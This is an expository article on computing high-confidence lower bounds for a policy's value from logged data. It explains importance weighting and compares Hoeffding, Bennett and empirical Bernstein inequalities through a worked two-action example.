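# Lower bounds on a policy's value from logged data using empirical Bernstein inequalities

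## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data collected while a different rule was in use. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, call such a rule a policy. In each case, a policy gives every available action a probability. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) lists recommendation, medication and budget allocation among the uses, and cites the cost and risk of live trials as the reason to use old data. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses data from finished A/B tests, which assign people to variants at fixed rates, to decide whether a policy that adapts to each person is worth deploying.

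An estimate made this way can be far off, so it is risky to switch policies based on the estimate alone. A high-confidence lower bound, computed from the same records, is a value that the new policy's average reward exceeds with a confidence chosen beforehand. Empirical Bernstein inequalities give such a bound from the mean, sample variance and range of suitably reweighted rewards.

### One decision per case

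The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. Each case arrives with a context $x$, such as a website visitor's features. The policy picks an action $a$, and a reward follows immediately, with no effect on later cases. The logging policy $\mu$, often called the behaviour policy, chose the actions in the data. The target policy $\pi$, often called the evaluation policy, is the one we want to evaluate. A policy's value $V(\pi)$ is the expected reward when that policy chooses the actions, averaged over contexts and the policy's own random choices.

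Each log entry holds a context $x$, an action $a$, a reward and a propensity, which is the logging policy's probability $\mu(a \mid x)$ of choosing that action in that context. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) can treat the propensities as known because the designer of the logging policy sets them.

Take two actions, no context, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

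| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Target policy's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of success | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Importance weight | 1/9 | 9 |
| Share of the log that is a success on this action | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The logging policy's value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, and the target policy's is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68. An analyst knows the first two rows but must learn about the success probabilities from the log. The plain average of the logged rewards settles near 0.52, so it can't be used to estimate the target policy's value.

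Importance weighting corrects for the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The importance weight of an entry is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity, $w = \pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x)$. The logging policy picks A nine times as often as the target policy would, so each A counts for a ninth, while each B counts nine times. Multiplying the reward by the weight gives the weighted return, which in the example is 0, 1/9 or 9. Its range, the known interval within which every weighted return must lie, is therefore [0, 9], even if no 9 appears in the data.

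The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value: over repeated datasets it comes out right on average. Write $\bar r(a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[wR] = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,\bar r(a)$$

$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}_\mu[wR]} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\bar r(a) = V(\pi).$$

With contexts, the same cancellation happens at every $x$, and averaging over $x$ completes the argument. In the example, the sum is 0.45 × 1/9 + 0.07 × 9 = 0.05 + 0.63 = 0.68.

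The cancellation requires $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* calls this common support, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it positivity. If the logging policy always picked A, the B term would vanish from the sum and the expected average would be 0.05 regardless of B's success rate. The same problem can arise with logs from any deterministic policy, or from before an action existed.

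With only two actions, an analyst could estimate the target policy's value without weights by averaging the rewards of A and B separately and combining the averages in the target policy's proportions. In real data, the same context rarely appears twice, so this method usually needs a fitted model of the reward, and Rawat points out that a misspecified model biases the estimate. Weighting needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the actions.

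### Episodes of several decisions

A doctor who adjusts a dose at every visit makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next. In such problems, each data point is an episode, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. An episode's return is its total reward, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected return.

An episode's probability is a product of factors. Some belong to the environment (how the patient's state changes, what reward follows), while the others are the policy's probabilities for the actions taken. Dividing the episode's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy cancels every environment factor and leaves

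$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the state the policy sees at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The analyst can compute this weight without knowing how patients respond to anything. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proves the identity for environments that the policy observes only in part, and the two-line proof above carries over with whole episodes in place of single actions.

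Multiplication quickly makes the weights extreme. If the running example's choice came up twice per episode, the weights would be 1/81, 1 and 81. With ten choices per episode, the largest would be 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

Thomas illustrates this in a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares for up to 100 steps. The logging policy picks among four directions at random, so the ratio at a step is close to 4 when the target policy would almost certainly make the logged move. His upper bound on the weighted return was about 8.9 × 10⁵⁹, but the largest among 500,000 logged episodes was 68.261. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero. The average over all episodes was 0.900, equal to the target policy's true value to three decimals. The estimator is unbiased, but an estimate from a single episode would have been too low at least 70% of the time.

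### Why the average cannot justify deployment

The two-action example has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the log holds 100 cases. On average, seven are successes on B, each of which adds 0.09 to the estimate, while all the successes on A together add about 0.05. Roughly one log in six contains four or fewer successes on B, giving an estimate of about 0.41 or lower. Roughly one in six contains ten or more, giving an estimate of about 0.95 or higher.

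If B's success probability were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the target policy's value would drop to 0.41, below the logging policy's 0.49, and deploying it would be a mistake. About one log in ten would still contain seven or more successes on B and give an estimate of around 0.68 or above. Someone who sees only the estimate of 0.68 therefore cannot tell whether B's success probability is 0.7 or 0.4.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) named the problem of computing a lower bound on a target policy's value from logged episodes at a given confidence level. Thomas et al. argued that point estimates were not enough because off-policy estimates have high variance and existing methods for sequential problems attached no confidence to them. One of their test problems was choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor, where deploying a bad policy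 can be expensive. They also listed patient diagnosis and automatic administration of the anaesthetic propofol among the applications held back by safety concerns. Their bound relied on truncating large weighted returns.

Thomas adds lack of trust as a reason. Reinforcement learning algorithms had a reputation for being brittle and needing expert tuning and luck, so users often did not adopt the policies they proposed. He knew of two earlier attempts at practical confidence bounds. One, by Mannor and colleagues in 2007, fitted a model of the environment, but its error formulas contained the true transition probabilities, which are unknown. The other, by Bottou and colleagues in 2013, was similar to his own approach but gave only approximate guarantees.

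Later papers repeated this criticism. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls a high predicted value "insufficient" without a lower bound at a preset confidence level, and *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) applies the same requirement to decisions such as medical treatment.

### What the confidence refers to

Let $D$ be the dataset and $L(D)$ a number that some fixed recipe computes from it. $L(D)$ is a lower bound at confidence $1-\delta$ if

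$$\Pr_D\big(L(D) \le V(\pi)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The subscript means that the probability is taken over datasets. Another week of logging would bring different cases, actions and rewards, and so a different $L(D)$. The target policy and its value, 0.68 in the example, stay fixed. At $\delta = 0.05$, $L(D)$ may exceed the true value in at most 5% of repeated datasets.

Once the data have been collected, neither the bound nor the policy's performance is random. Thomas reports that people often got this wrong when he presented the work, and he gives the example of a researcher who computes a bound of 0.8 for an executive. The researcher may say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the policy's performance, but not that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the claim "at least 0.8" is already either true or false.

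The probability that a certified policy is good depends on how common good policies are among the candidates, which the bound does not take into account. A policy is certified when its lower bound exceeds a required value fixed in advance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate policies, each on its own fresh dataset, and 900 of them fall short of the requirement. A 95% procedure may wrongly certify up to 45 of those. If it also certifies half of the 100 good policies, then 45 of the 95 certified policies should not be deployed, even though the procedure erred on no more than 5% of the datasets, as guaranteed.

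### Hoeffding's inequality

The oldest way to get such a bound here needs only the mean and the range. In a paper of 1963, reprinted in his collected works as Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, Wassily Hoeffding limited the probability that a sum of independent bounded variables strays above its expectation. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, for variables $X_i$ with $a_i \le X_i \le b_i$ and sum $S_n$,

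$$\Pr\big(S_n - \mathbb{E}[S_n] \ge t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2}\right).$$

Let every $X_i$ be a weighted return in $[0, b]$ with expectation $V(\pi)$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, solving for $t$ and dividing by $n$ gives a lower bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

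The subtracted term is the margin. In the example, $b = 9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.00 and the margin is about 0.348 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.110 at $n = 10{,}000$. If the average weighted return equals the true value of 0.68, the bound is 0.332 with 1,000 cases, too low to show that the target policy beats the logging policy's 0.52. With 10,000 cases the bound is 0.570, which is high enough. The bound passes 0.52 at around 4,740 cases. With 100 cases the margin is 1.10 and the bound falls below zero, which adds no information because the value is already known to be at least zero.

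Some papers, such as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), use $\ln(2/\delta)$ under the root. That version limits errors in both directions at once and would widen the margin at a thousand cases to 0.387. The one-sided form is the right one here because a decision about deployment usually depends only on whether the value might be lower than the estimate.

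For comparison, a live trial of the target policy would produce unweighted rewards between 0 and 1, and the margin at a thousand cases would be 0.039. Using the other policy's log makes the margin nine times as wide. Since the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, matching the live trial's precision would take 81 times as many cases.

The reason for the width is visible in the proof. For any variable confined to an interval of length $b$, and any $\lambda > 0$, Hoeffding's argument uses

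$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X - \mathbb{E}[X])}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 b^2/8}.$$

Multiplying these factors over $n$ independent cases and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the exponent $-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2$ for an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the mean. This exponent depends on $X$ only through $b$. Twice the coefficient of $\lambda^2$ in each factor's exponent is $b^2/4$, the largest variance possible on an interval of length $b$. A variable has this variance only if it takes the two endpoint values with equal probability. In the example, the weighted return would have to be 0 or 9 with equal probability, giving a mean of 4.5, which no policy could have when rewards never exceed 1.

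Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, says that the 1963 results were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand supplied factors missing from two of the theorems. Hoeffding's margin depends on the range of the weighted returns but not on how they are spread within it, which the log also shows. In the example, about 93 in every 100 weighted returns are 0 or 1/9, yet the margin is 0.348, the same as if they were spread across the whole interval. A bound that uses the observed spread could reduce this margin, but it must allow for error in the spread, which is estimated from the same data.

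## The empirical Bernstein inequality and its proof

The margin in Bennett's inequality (1962) depends on the variance, so the inequality can only be used when the variance is known. In *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009), Maurer and Pontil removed that requirement by estimating the variance from the same data and widening the margin to allow for the error in the estimate.

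### Bennett's inequality

Hoeffding's proof limits the expectation of $e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}[X])}$ using the range alone. Bennett's inequality follows from the fact that $(e^u-1-u)/u^2$ increases with $u$. A weighted return $X$ in $[0,b]$ cannot exceed its expectation by more than $b$, so for any $\lambda > 0$

$$e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}[X])} \le 1+\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}[X])+\frac{e^{\lambda b}-1-\lambda b}{b^2}\,(X-\mathbb{E}[X])^2.$$

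On taking expectations, the middle term vanishes and the squared deviation becomes the variance $\sigma^2$. Since $1+x \le e^x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}[X])}\big] \le \exp\!\left(\sigma^2\,\frac{e^{\lambda b}-1-\lambda b}{b^2}\right).$$

For small $\lambda$, the exponent is close to $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, while Hoeffding's is $\lambda^2b^2/8$. The variance $\sigma^2$ replaces $b^2/4$, the largest variance possible. In the running example, the squared weighted return is 81 in 7% of cases and 1/81 in 45%, so its expectation is about 5.68. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.68², gives a variance of about 5.21, compared with 20.25 for $b^2/4$.

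Multiplying the factors over $n$ independent cases and choosing the best $\lambda$ shows that the average $\bar X$ exceeds its expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\sigma^2}{b^2}\,h\!\left(\frac{b\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\right)\right), \qquad h(u)=(1+u)\ln(1+u)-u.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ requires the inverse of $h$, which has no simple formula. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, use the upper limit $h^{-1}(x) \le \sqrt{2x}+x/3$. It turns the tail probability into a lower bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

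$$V(\pi) \ge \bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Many textbooks first replace $h(u)$ with the smaller expression $u^2/(2(1+u/3))$ and call the result Bernstein's inequality. Wang and Ramdas point out that this gives a looser bound. Solving that inequality for $\varepsilon$ and simplifying in the same way gives 2/3 in the last term instead of 1/3.

With 1,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, Bennett's margin in the running example is 0.186, a little over half of Hoeffding's 0.348. But an analyst could not compute Bennett's margin, because it requires the variance. Successes on B contribute 5.67 of the expected square of 5.68, so the analyst would need to know how often B succeeds to calculate the variance.

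### The bound with the sample variance

The sample variance of $n$ observations is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(X_i-X_j)^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n(X_i-\bar X)^2.$$

Maurer and Pontil's Theorem 4 concerns independent, identically distributed variables $Z_i$ in $[0,1]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Z^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

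This limits the mean from above, whereas a decision about deployment needs a limit from below. Reversing the variable is enough. Take $Z_i = 1-X_i/b$, which lies in $[0,1]$ whenever $X_i$ lies in $[0,b]$. The mean of $Z$ is $1-V(\pi)/b$, its sample average is $1-\bar X/b$, and its sample variance is $\hat\sigma^2/b^2$, because reversing a set of numbers leaves their spread unchanged. Putting these into the theorem, multiplying by $b$ and rearranging gives

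$$V(\pi)\ge \bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is either in the log or known beforehand. The first subtracted term is the variance term and the second is the range term.

### The proof

The proof splits the allowed failure probability $\delta$ in half. One half covers the chance that the average is too far from its expectation, and the other covers the chance that the sample variance is too small.

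Bennett's inequality at $\delta/2$ handles the average. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$,

$$V(\pi)\ge \bar X-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{b\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The unknown $\sigma$ needs an upper limit. Maurer and Pontil's Theorem 10 supplies one. Rescaled to $[0,b]$ and applied at $\delta/2$, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta/2$

$$\sigma\le\hat\sigma+b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

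To prove it they take $b=1$ and ask how far $n\hat\sigma^2$ could fall if a single observation changed. The fall is never more than 1. If one squares the largest possible fall for each observation and adds up the squares, the total is at most $n/(n-1)$ times $n\hat\sigma^2$ itself. When the sample variance is small, then, no single observation can lower it by much. Probabilists call such a quantity self-bounding, and a known inequality for self-bounding quantities gives

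$$\Pr\big(\sigma^2-\hat\sigma^2>s\big)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-1)s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Write $c=\ln(2/\delta)/(2(n-1))$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta/2$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$,

$$\sigma^2-2\sigma\sqrt{c}\le\hat\sigma^2.$$

Adding $c$ to both sides completes the square on the left and gives $(\sigma-\sqrt c)^2\le\hat\sigma^2+c$. Taking square roots and using $\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+c}\le\hat\sigma+\sqrt c$ gives $\sigma\le\hat\sigma+2\sqrt c$, which is the theorem for $b=1$.

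The factor $\sigma^2$ in the exponent matters most when the variance is small. An inequality that used only the largest possible effect of one observation would lack this factor. Wang and Ramdas had this problem when they extended the bound from numbers to matrices, because they knew of no self-bounding argument for matrices. The second term in their version with the ordinary sample variance shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/4}$ instead of $1/n$.

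Each of the two statements fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, so the chance that at least one fails is at most $\delta$. This is the union bound, and it holds however the two failures are related. When both statements are true, the limit on $\sigma$ can go into Bennett's inequality:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2b\ln(2/\delta)}{\sqrt{n(n-1)}}.$$

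Replacing both $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$ and the $n$ from Bennett's inequality with the slightly smaller $n-1$ gives the two range terms the same denominator. Their coefficients, 2 and 1/3, add up to 7/3, so six-sevenths of the combined range term comes from not knowing the variance.

In the running example with 1,000 cases, suppose the sample standard deviation equals the true one, 2.28. Theorem 10 adds 0.77, so the proof uses a standard deviation of 3.06. The margin of 0.274 consists of 0.196 from the variance term, 0.066 from the error in the standard deviation and 0.011 from the range term in Bennett's inequality.

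The 2 in $\ln(2/\delta)$ counts one direction of error and the estimate of the variance, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. In the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, it counts the two directions of error. A two-sided interval can fail in three ways here, so the same proof gives $\ln(3/\delta)$. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) cites the 2009 inequality for a two-sided limit that holds at $m$ settings at once and writes $\ln(2m/\delta)$, but this argument would justify only $\ln(3m/\delta)$.

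### Cases with different distributions

Theorem 4 assumes that all cases come from the same distribution. Theorem 11 in the same paper has the same formula and asks only that the cases be independent. Bennett's inequality still holds in that setting, with the average of the individual variances in place of $\sigma^2$. The expected sample variance is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\frac1n\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(X_i)+\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i,j}\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i]-\mathbb{E}[X_j]\big)^2.$$

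The second sum cannot be negative, so differences between the cases' expectations can only raise the expected sample variance above the average used in Bennett's inequality. This makes the bound more conservative.

This matters when the logging policy changes partway through a log. Suppose the first 500 cases in the running example came from the usual logging policy and the next 500 from one that picked A and B with equal probability, with the time of the switch fixed in advance. The weights in the second half are 0.2 and 1.8. Every weighted return still has expectation 0.68, but the variance is 5.21 in the first half and 0.68 in the second. The theorem applies to the whole log with $b=9$, and the margin falls from 0.274 to about 0.225.

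If the success probabilities drifted during logging, the bound would apply to the target policy's average value over the logged cases, which may differ from its value next month. A logging policy that learns from earlier rewards makes the cases dependent, so Theorem 11 does not apply.

### What the two terms protect against

The variance term allows for ordinary variation in the log, which will contain somewhat more or fewer successes on B than expected. The sample variance measures how much this can move the average. The term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, like the whole margin in Hoeffding's inequality.

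The range term is needed because the sample variance does not reflect values missing from the sample. For the upper limit that Maurer and Pontil state, the risk is that large values are missing. In the running example, nearly one in four logs of 20 cases contains no success on B. The weighted returns in such a log are all 0 or 1/9, with an average of about 0.05 and a tiny sample variance. An upper limit made from the average and the variance term alone would be about 0.09, though the true value is 0.68. Adding the range term, about 4.1 at this sample size, puts the limit above the true value, but so far above it that the limit is useless.

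The same log is harmless for a lower bound, because missing large returns make the average too low. Missing low values are dangerous because they make it too high. Suppose a company tries out a policy directly, so that every weight is 1 and $b=1$, and sees 100 successes in 100 cases. The sample variance is zero, so without a range term the lower bound would be 1, which would guarantee that the policy never fails. Yet a policy that fails 3% of the time produces 100 straight successes in nearly 5% of such trials, so no valid 95% procedure could put the bound much above 0.97 after a perfect record. The empirical Bernstein bound is 0.913 and Hoeffding's is 0.878.

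One-seventh of the range term comes from Bennett's inequality. Even when the variance is known, a log may contain more of the rare large returns than expected, and this part of the term covers the resulting error. Counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than a normal curve with the same variance.

In the running example, 93 in 100 weighted returns are 0 or 1/9, so a log is very unlikely to lack low values. A log with too few successes on B has too small a sample variance, but its average is also too low, so the two errors offset each other in a lower bound. The proof must still add their probabilities as though either could make the bound false, because the theorem covers every distribution on $[0,b]$, including the one behind the 100 successes. Most of the range term therefore lowers the bound without a matching benefit when the returns are mostly small and occasionally huge, as importance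 weighting tends to make them.

The range term grows in proportion to $b$, whatever the log contains. In Thomas's gridworld, where the range is about 8.9 × 10⁵⁹ and the log has 500,000 episodes, that term alone would be about 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ at 95% confidence. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) calls Bernstein's inequality and similar tools "ill-suited" to off-policy evaluation because of such heavy-tailed weights. The paper does use the empirical Bernstein inequality for bounded quantities, to decide when a simulation within its method has run long enough.

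### Comparison with Hoeffding's bound

The margins below are for the running example at 95% confidence, with the true variance of 5.21 in place of the sample variance.

| Cases | Hoeffding | Bennett, variance known | Empirical Bernstein | Range term's share of the empirical Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.348 | 0.186 | 0.274 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.008 |

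With 100 cases, the range term in the empirical Bernstein margin alone exceeds the value being bounded. Hoeffding's margin is narrower, but both lower bounds are below zero and therefore useless. The two margins are equal at about 260 cases, and beyond that the empirical Bernstein margin is narrower. With 1,000 cases and an average of 0.68, the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.406 and Hoeffding's is 0.332. Both are below the logging policy's value of 0.52, so neither shows that the target policy is better. Showing that requires a margin below 0.16, which takes about 2,400 cases with the empirical Bernstein inequality and about 4,700 with Hoeffding's. If the variance were known, Bennett's inequality would need about 1,330.

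These counts assume that the average is exactly 0.68. In practice it falls below that about half the time, and a log of 2,400 cases would then fail to certify the target policy. For a 90% chance of certifying it, the log needs roughly 4,000 cases with the empirical Bernstein inequality and 7,600 with Hoeffding's. The sample variance also varies from log to log. For example, a log of 1,000 cases could easily have 62 successes on B instead of the expected 70. Its average would then be about 0.61, its sample variance about 4.7 and its bound about 0.345.

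Even with unlimited data, the empirical Bernstein inequality is not always tighter than Hoeffding's. Its variance term contains $\ln(2/\delta)$ where Hoeffding's contains $\ln(1/\delta)$, so at 95% confidence it is eventually tighter only if the standard deviation is below about 90% of $b/2$, the largest possible value. In the running example, the standard deviation is 51% of that maximum. The condition fails if returns are split almost evenly between the two ends of the range, but importance weighting rarely produces such returns.

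If analysts compute both bounds and report the larger, they can't claim the same confidence for it. Each bound can be false in up to 5% of datasets, and the larger is false whenever either one is. To keep the original confidence, they can choose one bound before seeing the data, or compute each at $\delta/2$ and report the larger.

### Earlier versions and later sharpenings

The inequality is slightly older than Maurer and Pontil's 2009 paper. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, proved a similar one while studying algorithms that choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Their method accounts for how much each option's rewards have varied so far. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, used the bound to decide when a sampling procedure has collected enough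 data, and Maurer and Pontil credit that paper with the name "empirical Bernstein bound". Maurer and Pontil describe their constant as slightly better than that of Audibert and colleagues and their proof as new. They also extended the bound to many functions at once and used it to build a learning method that penalises variance.

The earlier proofs do without self-bounding quantities. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) starts from the identity

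$$\frac1n\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(X_i-\mathbb{E}[X])^2-(\bar X-\mathbb{E}[X])^2.$$

The first term on the right is an average of independent bounded variables whose expectation is the true variance, so standard inequalities bound how far it can fall below that variance. The second term is the squared error of the sample mean, which must be bounded separately.

The 2025 textbook reports a 2013 result by Gao and Zhou that tightens the inequality by replacing $n-1$ with $n$ in the range term when there are at least five cases. At 1,000 cases, this changes the example's margin by less than 0.0001.

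Dividing $\delta$ evenly is a larger source of inefficiency. Wang and Ramdas call an empirical bound "sharp" if its margin, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches the same limit as the margin of Bennett's inequality with known variance. The 2009 bound is not sharp, because its variance term contains $\ln(2/\delta)$ no matter how much data is logged. At 95% confidence, this makes the margin about 11% wider than Bennett's when $n$ is large. Wang and Ramdas fix this by giving the variance estimate only $\delta/n$ of the permitted error and leaving the rest to the average. The range term then grows, because the bound on the standard deviation must hold with much higher confidence.

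The simulation also included a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas whose proof avoids the division. The proof compares each observation with a prediction made from the earlier ones and uses the squared differences directly, so it needs no separate bound on the variance. The simulation drew values uniformly between 0 and 1 and divided each bound's margin by the margin from Bennett's inequality with the variance known.

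| Cases | Maurer and Pontil | Uneven division of δ | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.002 |

The corresponding ratios for the 2009 bound in the running example are 2.16, 1.47 and 1.23 at the first three sample sizes, so not knowing the variance widens the margin by much the same factor for these skewed returns as for uniform ones. The uneven division would help little in the example. It would change the margin from 0.274 to 0.284 at 1,000 cases and from 0.070 to 0.068 at 10,000, and certification would still take about 2,400 cases. Avoiding the division helps considerably more at the sample sizes where the decision is in doubt, at least in the uniform simulation.

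Theorem 10 can also be tightened. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, trace its looseness to a worst-case limit on how much the sample variance can fluctuate. They estimate that fluctuation from the data instead. For variables in $[0,1]$ and large samples, the allowance for error in the variance is proportional to $2\sigma$ under Theorem 10 and to the standard deviation of $(X-\mathbb{E}[X])^2$ under their bound. The second allowance is never more than half the first, and in the running example it would be about 43% of it. Their simulations with one uniform and two beta distributions gave considerably narrower intervals for the standard deviation. The improvement for the mean is smaller, because the error in the standard deviation accounts for only 0.066 of the 0.274 at 1,000 cases and its share shrinks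 as the log grows.

The 2009 form remains in use despite these gains. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies Theorem 4 unchanged, and *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) builds on Theorem 11 because of its "clean and highly interpretable structure". Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) give Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein lower bounds for a policy's performance on each task in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They collect data by running the policy itself, so the returns are not importance-weighted and their range is that of the performance measure.

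## How importance weights determine the variance

Sharper versions of the inequality narrow the margin by about a quarter at 1,000 cases, but the importance weights affect it far more. For the same target policy, the variance of the weighted returns can differ more than a hundredfold between two logs of equal size. An analyst who knows the target and logging policies can predict most of that difference before seeing any rewards.

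### The second moment of the weights

The variance of a weighted return is its expected square minus the squared value:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu(wR)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2R^2]-V(\pi)^2.$$

In the running example, the variance is about 5.21. Entries on action B make up a tenth of the log but contribute 4.86 of the variance, about 93%. The weighted reward for a success on B is 8.32 above the mean of 0.68, while no weighted reward on A is more than 0.68 from the mean.

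Since rewards never exceed 1, the variance cannot exceed the second moment of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}=\sum_a\pi(a)\,w(a).$$

The last form is the average weight of actions drawn from the target policy. It is 8.11 in the example, and it can never exceed the largest weight, which is 9 here.

The weights average 1 under the logging policy, so subtracting 1 from their second moment gives their variance:

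$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]-1=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\mu(a))^2}{\mu(a)}.$$

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and grows without limit as the logging policy's probability of taking an action approaches zero while the target policy still takes it often. In the example it is 7.11, which is also the variance the weighted return would have if every action always succeeded. Returns in a live trial would then have no variance, so the divergence measures the variance that weighting alone adds.

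The effective sample size, $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, expresses the second moment of the weights as a number of cases. In the example, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 123. Analysts usually estimate it from the log as $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. This formula comes from self-normalized weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. If every reward has the same variance $s^2$ whatever the action, the self-normalized estimate has variance $s^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$ given the weights. An unweighted average of $m$ rewards has variance $s^2/m$, and setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

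The effective sample size of 123 overstates the precision of the plain average of weighted returns here. In a live trial of the target policy, each return would have a variance of 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218, which is one twenty-fourth of the weighted return's variance of 5.21. A thousand logged cases are therefore only as precise as about 42 live ones. The plain average also varies with the sum of the weights, and self-normalization removes most of that variation.

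The estimated effective sample size can also fail when overlap is worst. About one in eight logs of 20 cases contains no B. Every weight in such a log is 1/9, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 20, the highest possible. The average weight is a useful check, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 1/9.

Because the second moment depends only on the policies, it can replace the unknown variance in Bennett's inequality, which holds for any upper bound on the variance. Using the second moment of 8.11 instead of the variance of 5.21 gives a margin of 0.229 at 1,000 cases, narrower than the empirical Bernstein margin of 0.274. Showing that the target policy beats 0.52 then takes about 2,010 cases instead of 2,400, if the average is exactly 0.68. The empirical Bernstein inequality becomes tighter only beyond about 7,900 cases, when the gain from learning the true variance outweighs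 the extra margin needed to estimate it. This substitution is less convenient with contexts, because the second moment varies between contexts and the analyst needs its average or largest value.

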